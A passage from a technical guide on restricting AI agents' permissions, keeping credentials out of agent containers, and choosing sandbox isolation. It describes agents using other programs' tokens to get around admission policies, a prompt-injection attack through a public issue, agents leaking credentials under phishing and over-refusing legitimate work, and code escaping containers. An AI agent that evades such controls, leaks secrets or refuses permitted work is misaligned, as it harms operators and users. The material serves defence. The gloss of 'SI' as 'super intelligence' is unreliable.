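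Kubernetes examines the body at a later stage, called admission. An admission policy is a rule by which the cluster accepts or refuses a change according to its content. Podala Narasimha gives an example that applies to every service account in a namespace called `agents`. It stops these accounts from deleting workloads, from changing workloads in the agents' own namespace or in those that run Kubernetes itself, and from scaling anything to zero. The core of the last rule is one expression:

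```
object.spec.replicas > 0
```

If the scaling agent requests zero copies of the checkout service, Kubernetes verifies the agent's token, confirms that its role permits scaling, evaluates the expression and rejects the request. It accepts a request for six copies. If Kubernetes cannot evaluate the policy, it rejects the change.

The API server enforces the policy, so it still applies when an agent bypasses the gateway and calls the API directly. But the policy covers only identities in the `agents` namespace, so an agent can avoid it by using another program's token. The agents at Hugging Face found several such tokens.

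The policy is an illustration, and teams should test it before relying on it. The published version accepts a request that omits the number of copies. Kubernetes can leave out the number when it is zero in requests made through `deployments/scale`, so the policy may allow a request to scale to zero, which it is meant to block. Requiring the number to be present and above zero is safer.

A cut from 50 copies to one would also pass, although it could take the service down too. A policy can compare the new number with the old one and reject any cut of more than half, but the agent could still get from 50 to one in six requests. Setting a minimum number of copies for each service is simpler and prevents both the single large cut and the series of smaller ones.

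Podala Narasimha also suggests that an agent acting for a person can use Kubernetes' impersonation feature, which applies the person's permissions and records both names in the log. Kubernetes then treats the request as coming from the person, so the admission policy won't apply to it if the policy identifies agents by account name. A team that uses both features needs another way to mark the agent's requests.

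### Staged writes

Another approach is to hold back an agent's changes until it has finished, then have separate software check and apply them. GitHub does this in Agentic Workflows, a product that runs agents inside GitHub's automation service. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the agent can read the repository but can only propose changes to it. When the agent exits, conventional software with fixed rules checks the proposals in three ways:

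- It accepts only the kinds of change that the workflow's author has allowed, such as opening a pull request.
- It enforces a maximum number of each kind, for example three pull requests per run.
- It examines the content and removes unwanted material, such as secrets and web addresses.

A separate job then applies the changes that pass, using the write permission that the agent lacks. GitHub calls these changes safe outputs. *Safe Outputs* lists the default limits for each run, including one new issue, one pull request and ten review comments.

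This arrangement suits the build-repair agent. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the system exports the agent's edits as a patch, applies it to a new branch and opens a pull request. The pull request is a draft by default, and the agent cannot change that setting. The system rejects patches that touch more than 100 files or exceed one megabyte. It also rejects changes to protected files, including the automation settings, the instruction files that agents read and the package manifests that list the outside code a project uses.

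By default, pull requests opened this way do not start automated builds, which closes the route that the agents used at Hugging Face.

The defaults will block some good repairs. Builds often break because of a package version, and the fix is to edit a package manifest. GitHub offers a setting that pushes such a change to a branch and opens an issue to request human review. For the build-repair agent, using this setting is better than removing the protection.

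Checks that apply fixed rules to content can find a leaked password but cannot reliably tell a correct repair from a subtly harmful one. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a configurable step in which an AI model analyses the proposed changes. This may catch more, though injected text can mislead this model too. GitHub has also added limits on what the agent can read. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that shows the agent an item only if the author's relationship to the project, or the vetting the item has had, meets a set standard.

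The limits apply to each run, so 200 runs a day could still produce 200 bad pull requests. Surapani and colleagues describe this kind of problem, where each action is acceptable but the total is not, as one of the two main gaps in current systems. Safe outputs also do not guarantee human review, because a workflow's author can let them merge pull requests automatically. These descriptions come from the vendor and explain the design, but they do not report how it performed under attack.

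### Approving every action

Some teams have a person approve each action instead. For the build-repair agent, this would mean 8,000 decisions a day. If one call in 10,000 would do damage, the approver would see about 9,999 harmless requests for every harmful one and would soon start approving them all out of habit.

NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to an attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person accepts one to make the prompts stop. The post draws on public comments and conversations with people in the field and cites no measurements of people approving agents' actions. Even without such data, the number of calls makes approving each one impractical.

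Staging reduces the load to at most 200 pull requests a day, and each shows a complete change instead of one command out of 40. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes up to about 17 hours a day, spread among the teams that own the code. Reviewers can still tire, especially if nearly all the repairs are good.

Staging does not work when the agent needs the result of a change to continue. The scaling agent, for example, has to add copies of a service and see whether the load falls. For actions like this, the agent needs narrow permissions that let it act immediately, with human approval required only for the rare request outside them.

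ASD's ACSC and its partners say that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent under an attacker's control would decide that it did not need to ask. The agencies would require approval where mistakes could do serious damage or be hard to reverse, such as system resets and the deletion of important records. A person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

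### When an agent's needs are hard to predict

To apply least privilege, a team has to know what the agent will need. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, leaves open how to apply it to an agent whose actions may not be fully predictable. The build-repair agent is such a case, because its needs vary from run to run. If its permissions are too tight, repairs will fail, and a team under pressure may then give it full access.

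Coding agents use so many compilers, scripts and other programs that copying them all into the agent's container would have duplicated much of GitHub's existing set-up. GitHub instead gives the agent a read-only view of the whole virtual machine's file system and hides selected directories. The agent can find the tools it needs, but it can also read anything that GitHub or the workflow's author forgot to hide.

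The objection is strong against a fixed list of permitted commands but weaker against limits on which data and systems the agent can reach. Nobody knows beforehand which compiler the build-repair agent will need, but the company knows which repository's build failed. The software that starts the run can request access to that repository alone and let the access expire when the run ends. Each run can then reach only one of the 60 repositories. Podala Narasimha likewise recommends setting permissions for each task instead of for the agent as a product.

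Read-only defaults make some of the remaining uncertainty less risky, because the agent can investigate more widely than it can change things. When the agent requests more access, the system refuses and records the request, and the team can decide whether to grant that permission in future runs. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend expanding access in stages as evaluations justify it, and withdrawing access after failures. They also recommend checking permissions at every call. A system that checks only at the start may keep accepting a permission that no longer applies.

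Some tasks need broad access. For example, an agent tracing the cause of an outage may have to read logs and settings from dozens of services. Podala Narasimha draws on a rule of thumb, popularised by the programmer Simon Willison and formalised by Meta, that serious harm usually requires three things in the same session: untrusted text, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate externally or change something. The outage agent cannot avoid the first two, so its operators should remove the third and let it report only to the person who asked.

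Per-task limits also work only if the agent has no other way to get access. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a software flaw or find an abandoned credential to finish its task.

### Official advice and NIST's open questions

On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents from the Five Eyes agencies. ASD's ACSC and its partners say that organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also say that agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and that organisations should consider whether a simpler process, or dropping the task, would carry less risk.

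Under the guidance, organisations should classify an agent's actions by their likely impact, probability and how easily someone can reverse them, but it defines no exact threshold for low risk. By these criteria, opening a draft pull request is low risk, while merging it into a payment system is higher risk. Reducing the number of copies of a busy production service is harder to classify, because an operator can reverse it within minutes but customers may notice at once.

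Following the advice strictly would rule out many things companies already do with agents. The advice rests on the agencies' judgement and hypothetical scenarios, not measured rates of harm, but the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident two months later partly supports their caution about broad permissions.

NIST has so far published more questions than answers. Booth and colleagues ask, among other things:

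- Should an agent's identity last for one task or stay fixed?
- How should organisations issue, update and revoke an agent's keys?
- How can a system connect an agent's action to the person who authorised it?
- If an agent combines data from several sources, how sensitive is the result, and is the user allowed to see it?

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary of them and accepts further comments on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" here stands for "super intelligence"). The centre plans to produce a practical guide with example systems.

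Teams can already answer some of these questions well enough to proceed. They can give the build-repair agent a fixed identity, issue new permissions for each run and record the person's name beside the agent's. The question about combined data is harder. A developer may have permission to read each of 15 repositories, but an agent that reads them all in a minute could list every weak point in the company's software, and no single permission check would flag it.

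## Keeping credentials out of the agent's container

Narrow permissions limit what a credential can do, but they don't stop an agent from copying it. Anyone who receives the copy can use it from another machine, even after the run has ended. The build-repair agent needs a model provider key, a read-only source control token and a package store login, all of which can stay outside its container.

### Where credentials become exposed

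*InferD* (2026) describes a credential-stealing program caught on a decoy AI server. The program searched environment variables, configuration files, mounted secrets, service-account tokens and metadata services. An agent with a shell can search the same places. It can also leak credentials through the text its model works from, the code it writes and the output of the programs it runs.

| Where | How the credential leaks | Fix |
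|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Programs that the agent starts usually inherit them | Put a placeholder in the variable and keep the real value in a proxy |
| Configuration files | Files such as `.env`, `.npmrc` and `~/.aws/credentials` arrive with a mounted directory | Copy in only the source files the task needs |
| Service-account token | Kubernetes places it in the pod by default | Set `automountServiceAccountToken: false` |
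| Metadata service | Programs that can reach the address can ask for the machine's credentials | Block the address for the agent and its tool servers |
| The model's context | Text in the context spreads to logs, memory and the model's provider | Keep secrets out of prompts and tool results |
| Generated code | The agent writes a key it has read into a file and proposes the file | Make code refer to secrets by name, and scan every patch |
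| Debug output | The runtime passes printed text to the model | Remove the print statements, and filter output before the model receives it |

Deleting a variable from the agent's shell is not enough if another process still has it. GitHub lists `/proc`, the Linux directory that describes running processes, as a place where an agent could find secrets, along with SSH keys and workflow logs.

Mounting a directory read-only doesn't protect the keys in it, because an attacker only needs to read them. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists common credential files to leave out, including those for Git, Docker, Kubernetes and the large cloud providers. People also paste keys into files with harmless names. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox that never copies in the `.git` directory or known credential files. Before the run starts, it also rejects any other file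 that contains a secret the sandbox manages.

Secrets in the model's context are especially hard to clean up. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a user pastes a key into a chat, copies can end up in the conversation history, execution logs, the agent's memory, generated code and error messages. Deleting the message leaves the other copies in place, so the user should replace the key.

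A model with a secret in its context may disclose it. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested agents on phishing, and every model disclosed credentials. When explicitly asked to log in, the agents leaked credentials in 19.9% to 76.7% of cases. Without such a request, they leaked less but refused far more legitimate work. Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while its wrong refusal rate rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. Keeping the secret out of the context avoids this trade-off because the agent then has nothing to disclose.

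### Protecting the metadata service

A cloud machine's metadata service usually accepts requests from any program that can reach its local address, so network rules have to block the agent's access to it. Amazon's newer version requires callers to get a session token first. This stops many attacks in which an outsider tricks a server into forwarding a single request, but code inside the container can request the token itself.

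Blocking private and metadata addresses by name doesn't work, because anyone who owns a domain can point it at one of them. Ghosh's proxy looks up each name once, outside the sandbox, and refuses the connection if the result is a private or metadata address, even if the name is on the allowlist. Otherwise, it connects to the address it checked, so the domain's owner can't switch addresses between the check and the connection.

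Tool servers need the same protection. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a July 2026 audit of 414 internet-facing servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The audit found 68 vulnerabilities, some of which let an outsider make a server send requests to a cloud metadata service. An agent with no direct route to the metadata service could reach it through such a server.

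Some managed clusters also deliver workload identity through a local metadata address, so blocking that address completely can break programs that rely on it. Those programs should run in a different pod from the agent. Giving the machine's own identity very few permissions also helps. At Hugging Face, this stopped one agent from reading cluster secrets.

### What studies of leaks have found

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP. They searched the code and descriptions for signs of credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in a container with a Claude Code agent and fake credentials, three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile text in the material the skill read. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that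 behaved suspiciously.

They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues. Of these skills, 83 were malicious. The other 437 were careless, and their 1,371 issues fell into four groups:

| Where the credential went | Issues | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, debug output and service responses | 1,007 | 352 |
| Source code, documentation and configuration files | 249 | 107 |
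| Command lines and web addresses | 110 | 77 |
| Temporary files, caches and shell history | 5 | 5 |

Debug output is the main source of credential leaks because an agent runtime captures it as a tool result and adds it to the model's context. Without an agent, a developer who prints a token to check that a login works normally sees it only on their own screen. One Google Workspace skill printed both its access token and the longer-lived token used to renew it. Chen and colleagues recommend that runtimes filter out recognisable credentials before the model receives the output.

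Agents often use many skills, so their risk of a leak can be well above the 3.1% rate for a single skill. A team that picked 30 skills from this marketplace at random would have about a 61% chance of including at least one leaky skill. The true leak rate may be higher than 3.1%, since the initial search could miss unusual code and each test stopped after two minutes. Chen and colleagues state that 466 of the 520 skills leaked during normal execution. Their own tests suggest that fewer leak without an attacker, because 237 of the skills leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and qualified through the runs with hostile text.

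About 72% of the cases with credentials written into the code showed signs of AI assistance in the project's history. The study gives no comparable figure for skills without leaked credentials, so this doesn't prove that AI assistants caused the leaks. In *Coding agent horror stories*, Docker, which sells a sandbox for coding agents, puts the leak rate of AI-assisted code at about twice the baseline.

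*Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP tool servers, in which 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. It also cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) scanned 14,353 servers from the MCP registry and flagged insecure secrets in 99, or 0.69%. After correction for false alarms, the estimate was 0.26%. The results are compatible, because a server's published code can contain no secrets while the people who install it put keys in their own configuration files.

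In *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026), a scanner reported secrets in 76.9% of images, but only three of the 1,100 reports that the researchers checked were plausible live credentials. A team that scans its agents' patches should therefore expect many false alarms, and should test a suspected key only against the service that issued it.

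### Stored keys, short-lived tokens and proxies

A team can give an agent access to a service by storing a key in the container, issuing a short-lived token through workload identity, or using a credential proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and adds the real credential to permitted requests.

Workload identity replaces the stored key with a signed statement. The platform that runs the agent issues a signed statement identifying the program, for example the build-repair workflow for the checkout repository. The program presents it to the cloud provider, which checks the signed statement against the operator's rules and returns a credential that soon expires. According to GitHub's documentation, teams using Agentic Workflows can authenticate to Anthropic's and Google's models this way instead of storing an API key. The signed statement needs protection too, because a thief who copies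 it may be able to exchange it for a credential before it expires.

| | Stored key | Short-lived token | Credential proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief can copy from the container | A key that may work for months | A token that works for minutes | A placeholder that is useless without the proxy |
| What the agent can do during its run | Anything the key allows | Anything the token allows | Anything that both the proxy and the credential allow |
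| What the team has to maintain | Storage and replacement of the key | Identity rules that the destination accepts | The proxy and a correct list of destinations |

A 90-day key lasts 6,480 times as long as a 20-minute token, but switching to the token doesn't shrink a thief's opportunity in proportion, because automated misuse is fast. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University planted decoy keys in 300 public container images, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026). In the first 100 images, the median time before a bot used the Amazon key was 51 seconds, and the shortest was 7.86 seconds. Bots had used every key within 15 minutes. If those keys had been 20-minute tokens issued at publication, every one would still have worked when the first bot tried it.

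A token that expires after 20 minutes does stop thieves who wait longer than that to use it. Bots tested the decoy OpenAI keys soon after publication and then left them alone for weeks. About a month after the last image was published, someone sent 143 requests with one key in less than a day and emptied its account. The researchers suspect that thieves had been holding tested keys for resale.

Narrow permissions limited misuse. Some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody tried to run up charges on any of them. The timings come from public images, which attract more thieves than a private build container does, so they don't indicate how often theft happens. They do show that a stolen token can be in use before a person has read the alert, and the damage then depends on the token's permissions.

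A proxy can also use workload identity to get its own short-lived tokens, so neither the agent nor the proxy stores a long-lived key.

### One request through a credential proxy

Suppose the build-repair agent needs to read the latest changes to the checkout service from GitHub. In Ghosh's system, the agent runs in a microVM with no network card, so every connection must go through a proxy on the host machine.

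1. Before the run, the operator gives the real token to the proxy and binds it to one destination, `api.github.com`, and one header, `Authorization`. (A header is a labelled line at the top of a web request.) The agent receives a placeholder made of `tkbox_GH_` and 32 random-looking characters.
2. The agent sends its request with the placeholder where the token would normally go.
3. The proxy looks up the destination and checks its address. A separate program then decides whether to allow the connection and signs a record of the decision.
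4. The proxy checks that the encrypted connection names the same destination as the request.
5. The proxy decrypts the request. If the placeholder is in the right header, the proxy replaces it with the real token and sends the request on. If the placeholder or the token appears anywhere else, the proxy blocks the request.
6. GitHub answers. The proxy searches the answer for the real token, including versions in common encodings such as hexadecimal and base64, blanks out any match and passes the rest to the agent.

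Restricting the replacement to one header keeps the token out of content that a service might store and display, such as a comment. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes an experimental type of secret for which the proxy replaces the placeholder anywhere in the request. Some services require the key in the body and so need this type, but Docker recommends its ordinary method, which writes a header, wherever that works.

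The last step, searching the response for the token, matters because services sometimes repeat part of a request in an error message. The search finds only the encodings it was written to look for, so a service that returned the token in another form could still reveal it.

The proxy has to decrypt a request to insert a token into it, so the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate. Ghosh limits that certificate to the hosts that need a secret. Anthropic describes a simpler alternative, a custom tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request itself. The agent asks the tool for the latest changes and nobody has to decrypt its traffic, but each service needs its own tool.

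Some programs ignore proxy settings, as some versions of Node.js's `fetch` do by default. If such a program finds a route out that bypasses the proxy, it sends a placeholder instead of the token, so the request fails and the token stays safe.

The published tests are encouraging but small. Ghosh reports that the system passed all 13 end-to-end checks, including one in which the proxy blocked a secret in the wrong header. Kenney and colleagues tested a vault sold by their employer, Corvic AI, with 16 probes from inside its sandbox. An authenticated GitHub request succeeded, and the probes found no credential in the environment, in the files they checked, or in requests that three services echoed back. The probes did not test redirects or a compromised destination.

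One of their connections failed because the vault put the key in a header while the service expected it in the web address. No secret leaked, but a team in a hurry might respond to such a failure by pasting the key into the container, so it is worth testing each connection before the agent depends on it.

### GitHub's separation of agent, model proxy and tool gateway

By default, everything in a GitHub Actions job shares one virtual machine and trusts everything else on it, so any process can read keys from environment variables and configuration files. For Agentic Workflows, GitHub aimed to give the agent no secrets at all, and split the work among containers:

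| Container | What it holds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | No model or tool credentials | Runs the agent and its commands |
| API proxy | The key for the model provider | Adds the key to model calls |
| MCP gateway | The credentials for tools | Starts tool servers and passes requests to them |
| Firewall | The list of permitted destinations | Controls access to the internet |

If the build-repair agent ran there, it would call the model through the API proxy. To read a build log, it would send a request to the gateway, which would forward the request to a tool server holding a GitHub token. An injected instruction to print every environment variable would reveal neither the model API credential nor the GitHub token.

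Keeping credentials out of the agent's container makes the gateway a more valuable target. GitHub's diagram shows the gateway connected to the machine's powerful container-engine socket, presumably so it can start tool servers. The gateway therefore needs to be simple and well tested, and it should treat every message from the agent as hostile.

Teams on Kubernetes can get a similar separation within one pod. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that puts each tool server in its own container and gives a secret only to the container that needs it. The containers have separate files and processes but share a local network connection, so the agent can call a tool server without being able to read its memory or settings. Each agent also gets its own certificate when it starts, and the platform deletes that identity when the agent stops, which by default happens after five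 idle minutes. Benkovich and Valkov, whose company develops Agyn, report that a competing platform, kagent, puts model credentials in the pod's environment variables. Teams should check where an agent platform puts these credentials before they install it.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs and keeps their keys in a proxy on the developer's machine. Developers can install third-party kits, which are packages that set up an agent. A kit declares where each key should go, and the developer approves those destinations the first time the kit runs. According to Docker, the product prompts the developer again if the kit later requests a destination they haven't approved.

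From version 0.43.0, that protection had a gap. On later runs, the software checked whether the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic, but not whether the destination was still an approved one, according to *请升级*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. If a malicious update to a kit named a different server, the proxy would send the real key there without asking for approval. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw, CVE-2026-136998. It affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, and Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026, according to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026).

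The key stayed outside the microVM throughout, and nothing had to escape from the microVM. PCQuest reports that Kennedy's demonstration used a test credential and that the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

The fixed version enforces the approved destinations and ignores any approval that lists none, which is the safe way to handle an empty list. Docker had fixed a related weakness the same way on 3 November, according to its release notes, when version 0.51.0 stopped inserting custom secrets that had no destination.

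Some exceptions remain after upgrading. Docker's documentation says that kits in its oldest format receive the credentials they declare without any approval record, and that a kit can turn on a setting that passes real OAuth tokens into the sandbox. Teams should check for both before installing a kit. They should also pin each kit to a version they have reviewed, and keep the list of destinations somewhere a kit update cannot change it.

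### What a proxy cannot prevent

A proxy protects the secret, but the agent can still make harmful requests that the proxy permits. Noma Security demonstrated this in July 2026 with an attack called GitLost, described in Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*. Text in a public issue steered an agent in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. The attack didn't depend on stealing a credential, because the workflow already had permission to read private repositories and post public comments.

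Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats before and after adding their vault, on a scale up to 25. The rating for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the rating for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These are the vault developers' judgements, not measurements, but the difference makes sense because hiding a token doesn't change what the service allows its holder to do.

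Docker's handling of SSH keys has the same limit. Programs in the sandbox can't read the developer's private key, but they can have the host sign data with it. A compromised agent could therefore get a valid signature on a commit that the developer has never seen.

A proxy that decrypts requests can reduce the problem by checking more than the destination. For the build-repair agent, it could allow only read requests for the repository whose build failed. Some services accept reads and writes at the same web address and distinguish them only by the request body, so rules based on addresses can miss a write. If a write gets past the proxy, the service still refuses it because the agent's token is read-only.

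The agent can also run up a large bill without seeing the model provider's key. The proxy or the provider can cap spending on each run.

### Revocation and rotation

Revoking a credential disables it, while rotating it replaces it with a new one. In routine rotation, the team issues the new credential, switches everything that uses the old one to it, and then revokes the old one. After a suspected theft, the team should revoke first, even though some work will stop, because a thief may need less than a minute to use the stolen credential.

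A credential has to be revoked at the service that issued it, because deleting it from a file doesn't remove the copies. After Chen and colleagues reported the leaks they found, developers removed credentials from their repositories, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of those projects.

Changing a key in a vault may not take effect immediately. By default, Docker's proxy caches a value fetched from an outside password manager for 55 minutes, although a team can make it fetch the value every time. If a developer changes a secret that applies to all sandboxes, running sandboxes keep the old value until someone recreates them, but a change to a secret set for one sandbox takes effect immediately.

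Short-lived tokens can be hard to revoke because many services accept any unexpired token with a valid signature, without checking with the issuer that it hasn't been revoked. With a 20-minute token, the team may have to wait for it to expire or disable the whole identity at the destination. Checking permissions on every request avoids the delay. In LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy*, a sandbox acting on behalf of a person or key never has more than their current permissions, so narrowing the key's role also narrows the sandbox's access, and deleting the key ends it.

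Giving each agent its own credential makes revocation less disruptive. When many workloads share a credential, as they did at OpenAI, revoking it interrupts all of them, so responders may hesitate to do it.

Teams also have to decide which credentials to replace. In April 2026 the sandbox provider Daytona (2026) disclosed a flaw that exposed API keys inside sandboxes with administrator rights. It told affected customers to replace keys used before its fix on 9 April, including those in service accounts and automated build systems. It also told them to search their audit logs for key use, sandbox operations and administrative actions they couldn't trace to a known person or system.

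Logs are less helpful with the Docker flaw because they recorded that the proxy had allowed a connection, but not that it had added a key. A theft would therefore look like ordinary traffic. SC Media advises developers to replace their keys if they detect suspicious activity. If a third-party kit was updated while a developer was running an affected version, it is safer to replace every key the kit could use.

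A list of credentials makes these decisions faster. It should record each credential's owner, permissions and expiry date, the programs that use it, and the steps to revoke it. The team can then revoke a test credential on an ordinary working day and measure how long the agent's requests keep succeeding.

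## Choosing how strongly to isolate the agent's code

Even with few permissions and no credentials in its container, the build-repair agent runs code that nobody has reviewed. If that code escapes the container, it can use anything on the host machine, including other pods' tokens. Isolation methods differ in how much of the host's software the code can attack directly and in how many flaws it must exploit to escape.

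### How a system call reaches the hardware

When a test in the agent's container saves results to a file, it makes system calls to open and write to the file, and a kernel has to pass the data to a disk.

Process restrictions are the lightest method. The test runs as an ordinary program and calls the host's kernel directly. The kernel checks these calls against rules that the sandbox set before the test started. Seccomp, a Linux filter, blocks chosen types of system call. Landlock, another Linux feature, limits which files a program can open and which network ports it can use. If the rules allow the call, the kernel writes the file through its own disk driver. Code can escape if the rules are too loose or if a permitted call can trigger a flaw in the kernel.

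In an ordinary container, the call takes the same route to the same kernel, which looks up the file in the container's own file tree. Docker's default seccomp profile blocks about 44 types of call, according to Anthropic, and allows the rest. Code can escape through a flaw in the shared kernel or in the software that starts and manages containers. Datadog Security Labs' *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* reports five critical flaws in containerd, a widely used program of this kind. Someone able to create pods could use these flaws to take over the host, which is another reason to deny the agent that permission.

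gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) describes its two parts. Sentry intercepts the test's calls and handles most of them itself, and Gofer passes file requests to the host, whose kernel writes to the disk. Hostile code would normally have to exploit Sentry first, and then find a flaw in the host's kernel using the few calls that Sentry can make.

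In a microVM, the test's calls go to a guest kernel that serves only that sandbox. When the guest kernel writes to its virtual disk, the processor hands control to the host, where a virtual machine monitor such as Firecracker performs the write on a real disk. Kata Containers runs each Kubernetes pod in a small virtual machine of this kind. Code that takes over the guest kernel still controls only its own sandbox. To reach the host, it must exploit a flaw in the monitor, the host kernel's virtualisation code or the processor.

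The IoT paper ranks gVisor below Kata because the host's kernel still handles some of the container's calls. Anthropic rates both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent when set up correctly, and notes that a virtual machine is only as secure as its monitor and virtual devices. Neither source tested the ranking. Both methods stop the agent's code from calling the host's kernel directly, which matters more than the difference between them.

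### Start-up, memory and speed

Published start-up times vary because people time different things. Anthropic's figure for Firecracker, under 125 milliseconds, covers only the boot of the virtual machine. Two papers timed the whole wait:

- *Nanvix* (2026) measured the time from sending a request to a small web server that was not yet running until the answer arrived. The figures are medians of 1,000 starts on a 20-core Intel Xeon server with 32 GB of memory, using Firecracker 1.12.0 and gVisor's May 2025 release.
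- *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) measured the time to start a complete container from an image already on the machine. The figures are averages of five starts on an eight-core Xeon server with 16 GB.

| Method | *Nanvix* | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Linux process | 3 ms | – |
| Docker container | – | 572 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 684 ms |
| Kata Containers | – | 1,913 ms |
| Firecracker | 1,055 ms | 2,422 ms |
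| Firecracker from a snapshot | 69 ms | – |

Each paper promotes a rival system, whose developers had little reason to tune the others. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine that has already booted, removes most of Firecracker's startup delay. A team can also keep a few sandboxes running and assign one when a run starts.

Memory is a bigger constraint than start-up time on a busy host. The ordinary containers in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) each used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at peak, so 512 of them took about 100 GB, or 5% of a large server's memory. Firecracker adds less than 5 MB per microVM, but the guest's kernel and programs need memory too. Wu, Liao and Gu (2026) point out in *Tide* that the host usually keeps a microVM's peak memory reserved after a tool exits, even though the agent is then mostly waiting for the model.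 Their system returns that memory sooner. On six recorded tasks with three coding agents, it reduced the memory held by 34% to 45%, but the agents took 1% to 5% longer to run.

gVisor's effect on speed depends on the work. According to Anthropic, calculations run at full speed, simple system calls take about twice as long, and programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20% to 40%. It calls this acceptable because its agents spend most of their time waiting for a model. That reasoning fails for the build-repair agent, whose compilers and tests read thousands of files.

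*Goldilocks Isolation* includes a closer match, a build of the Linux kernel. The build took 1.7 to 2.6 times as long under gVisor as in Docker, and 1.6 to 2.2 times as long under Kata. These ranges cover both readings of the paper's results, which it gives as ambiguous percentages "faster". The build needed too much memory to run on the paper's Firecracker set-up.

Other programs on the same host can also slow a sandbox down. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one program beside up to seven others that kept requesting memory. The program slowed down in an ordinary container and under gVisor because both depend on the host kernel's memory allocator. Its speed held steady in Firecracker because the guest kernel reuses memory it already has.

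### The case for lighter isolation

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) argues that containers and microVMs are a poor fit for developers' own machines. An agent there may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a delay of a few hundred milliseconds on each is noticeable. Developers also often lack administrator rights and don't want to maintain an image for every task.

The open-source tool Sandlock applies Landlock and seccomp to each command without administrator rights. The kernel enforces rules known in advance. For decisions that depend on what the program is doing, such as which address it wants to contact, the kernel pauses the system call while a supervisor outside the sandbox decides. A team can therefore allow network access while packages install and remove it before the tests start. Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes until somebody accepts or discards them.

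On a six-core AMD machine with 8 GB of memory, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock overall. The Redis database ran as fast under Sandlock as without it. All ten checks of the rules gave the expected result, and Python, `make`, Node.js and `pytest` ran unmodified.

Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later and, according to Wang and Zheng, isn't designed to protect against kernel flaws. Its memory and process limits are meant for buggy programs, and control groups work better against hostile ones. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM for running hostile code from several customers on one machine.

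Lighter isolation is easier to justify when the realistic alternative is no isolation. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw shipped no sandbox in July 2026, and that Claude Code's was optional. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38%) currently ran a sandbox, seven had stopped using one, and 35 had never tried one.

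Prasakis, who describes the survey as informal, recruited people through professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich, and a course forum and chat channels at Georgia Tech. Even a random sample of 68 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use among developers generally may well be lower. The survey covers people's own agents, not agents on company clusters.

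Among those without a sandbox, 60% had never considered one, and about a quarter thought it was not worth the effort. Current and former users complained most about networking, setting up their tools again and sharing files with the host. Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, to remove these obstacles. It automatically shares the developer's current folder with the agent and lets the agent write to it. This is convenient, but the agent can then damage anything in the folder.

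### A rule for choosing

The choice depends on whose code runs, what else shares the machine, and how much harm a failure would do. If a case fits more than one row of this table, the team should use the strongest isolation method listed in those rows.

| Whose code runs | What shares the machine | Cost of an escape | Minimum isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own code and packages it trusts | One developer's work | Lost work that backups can restore | Process restrictions |
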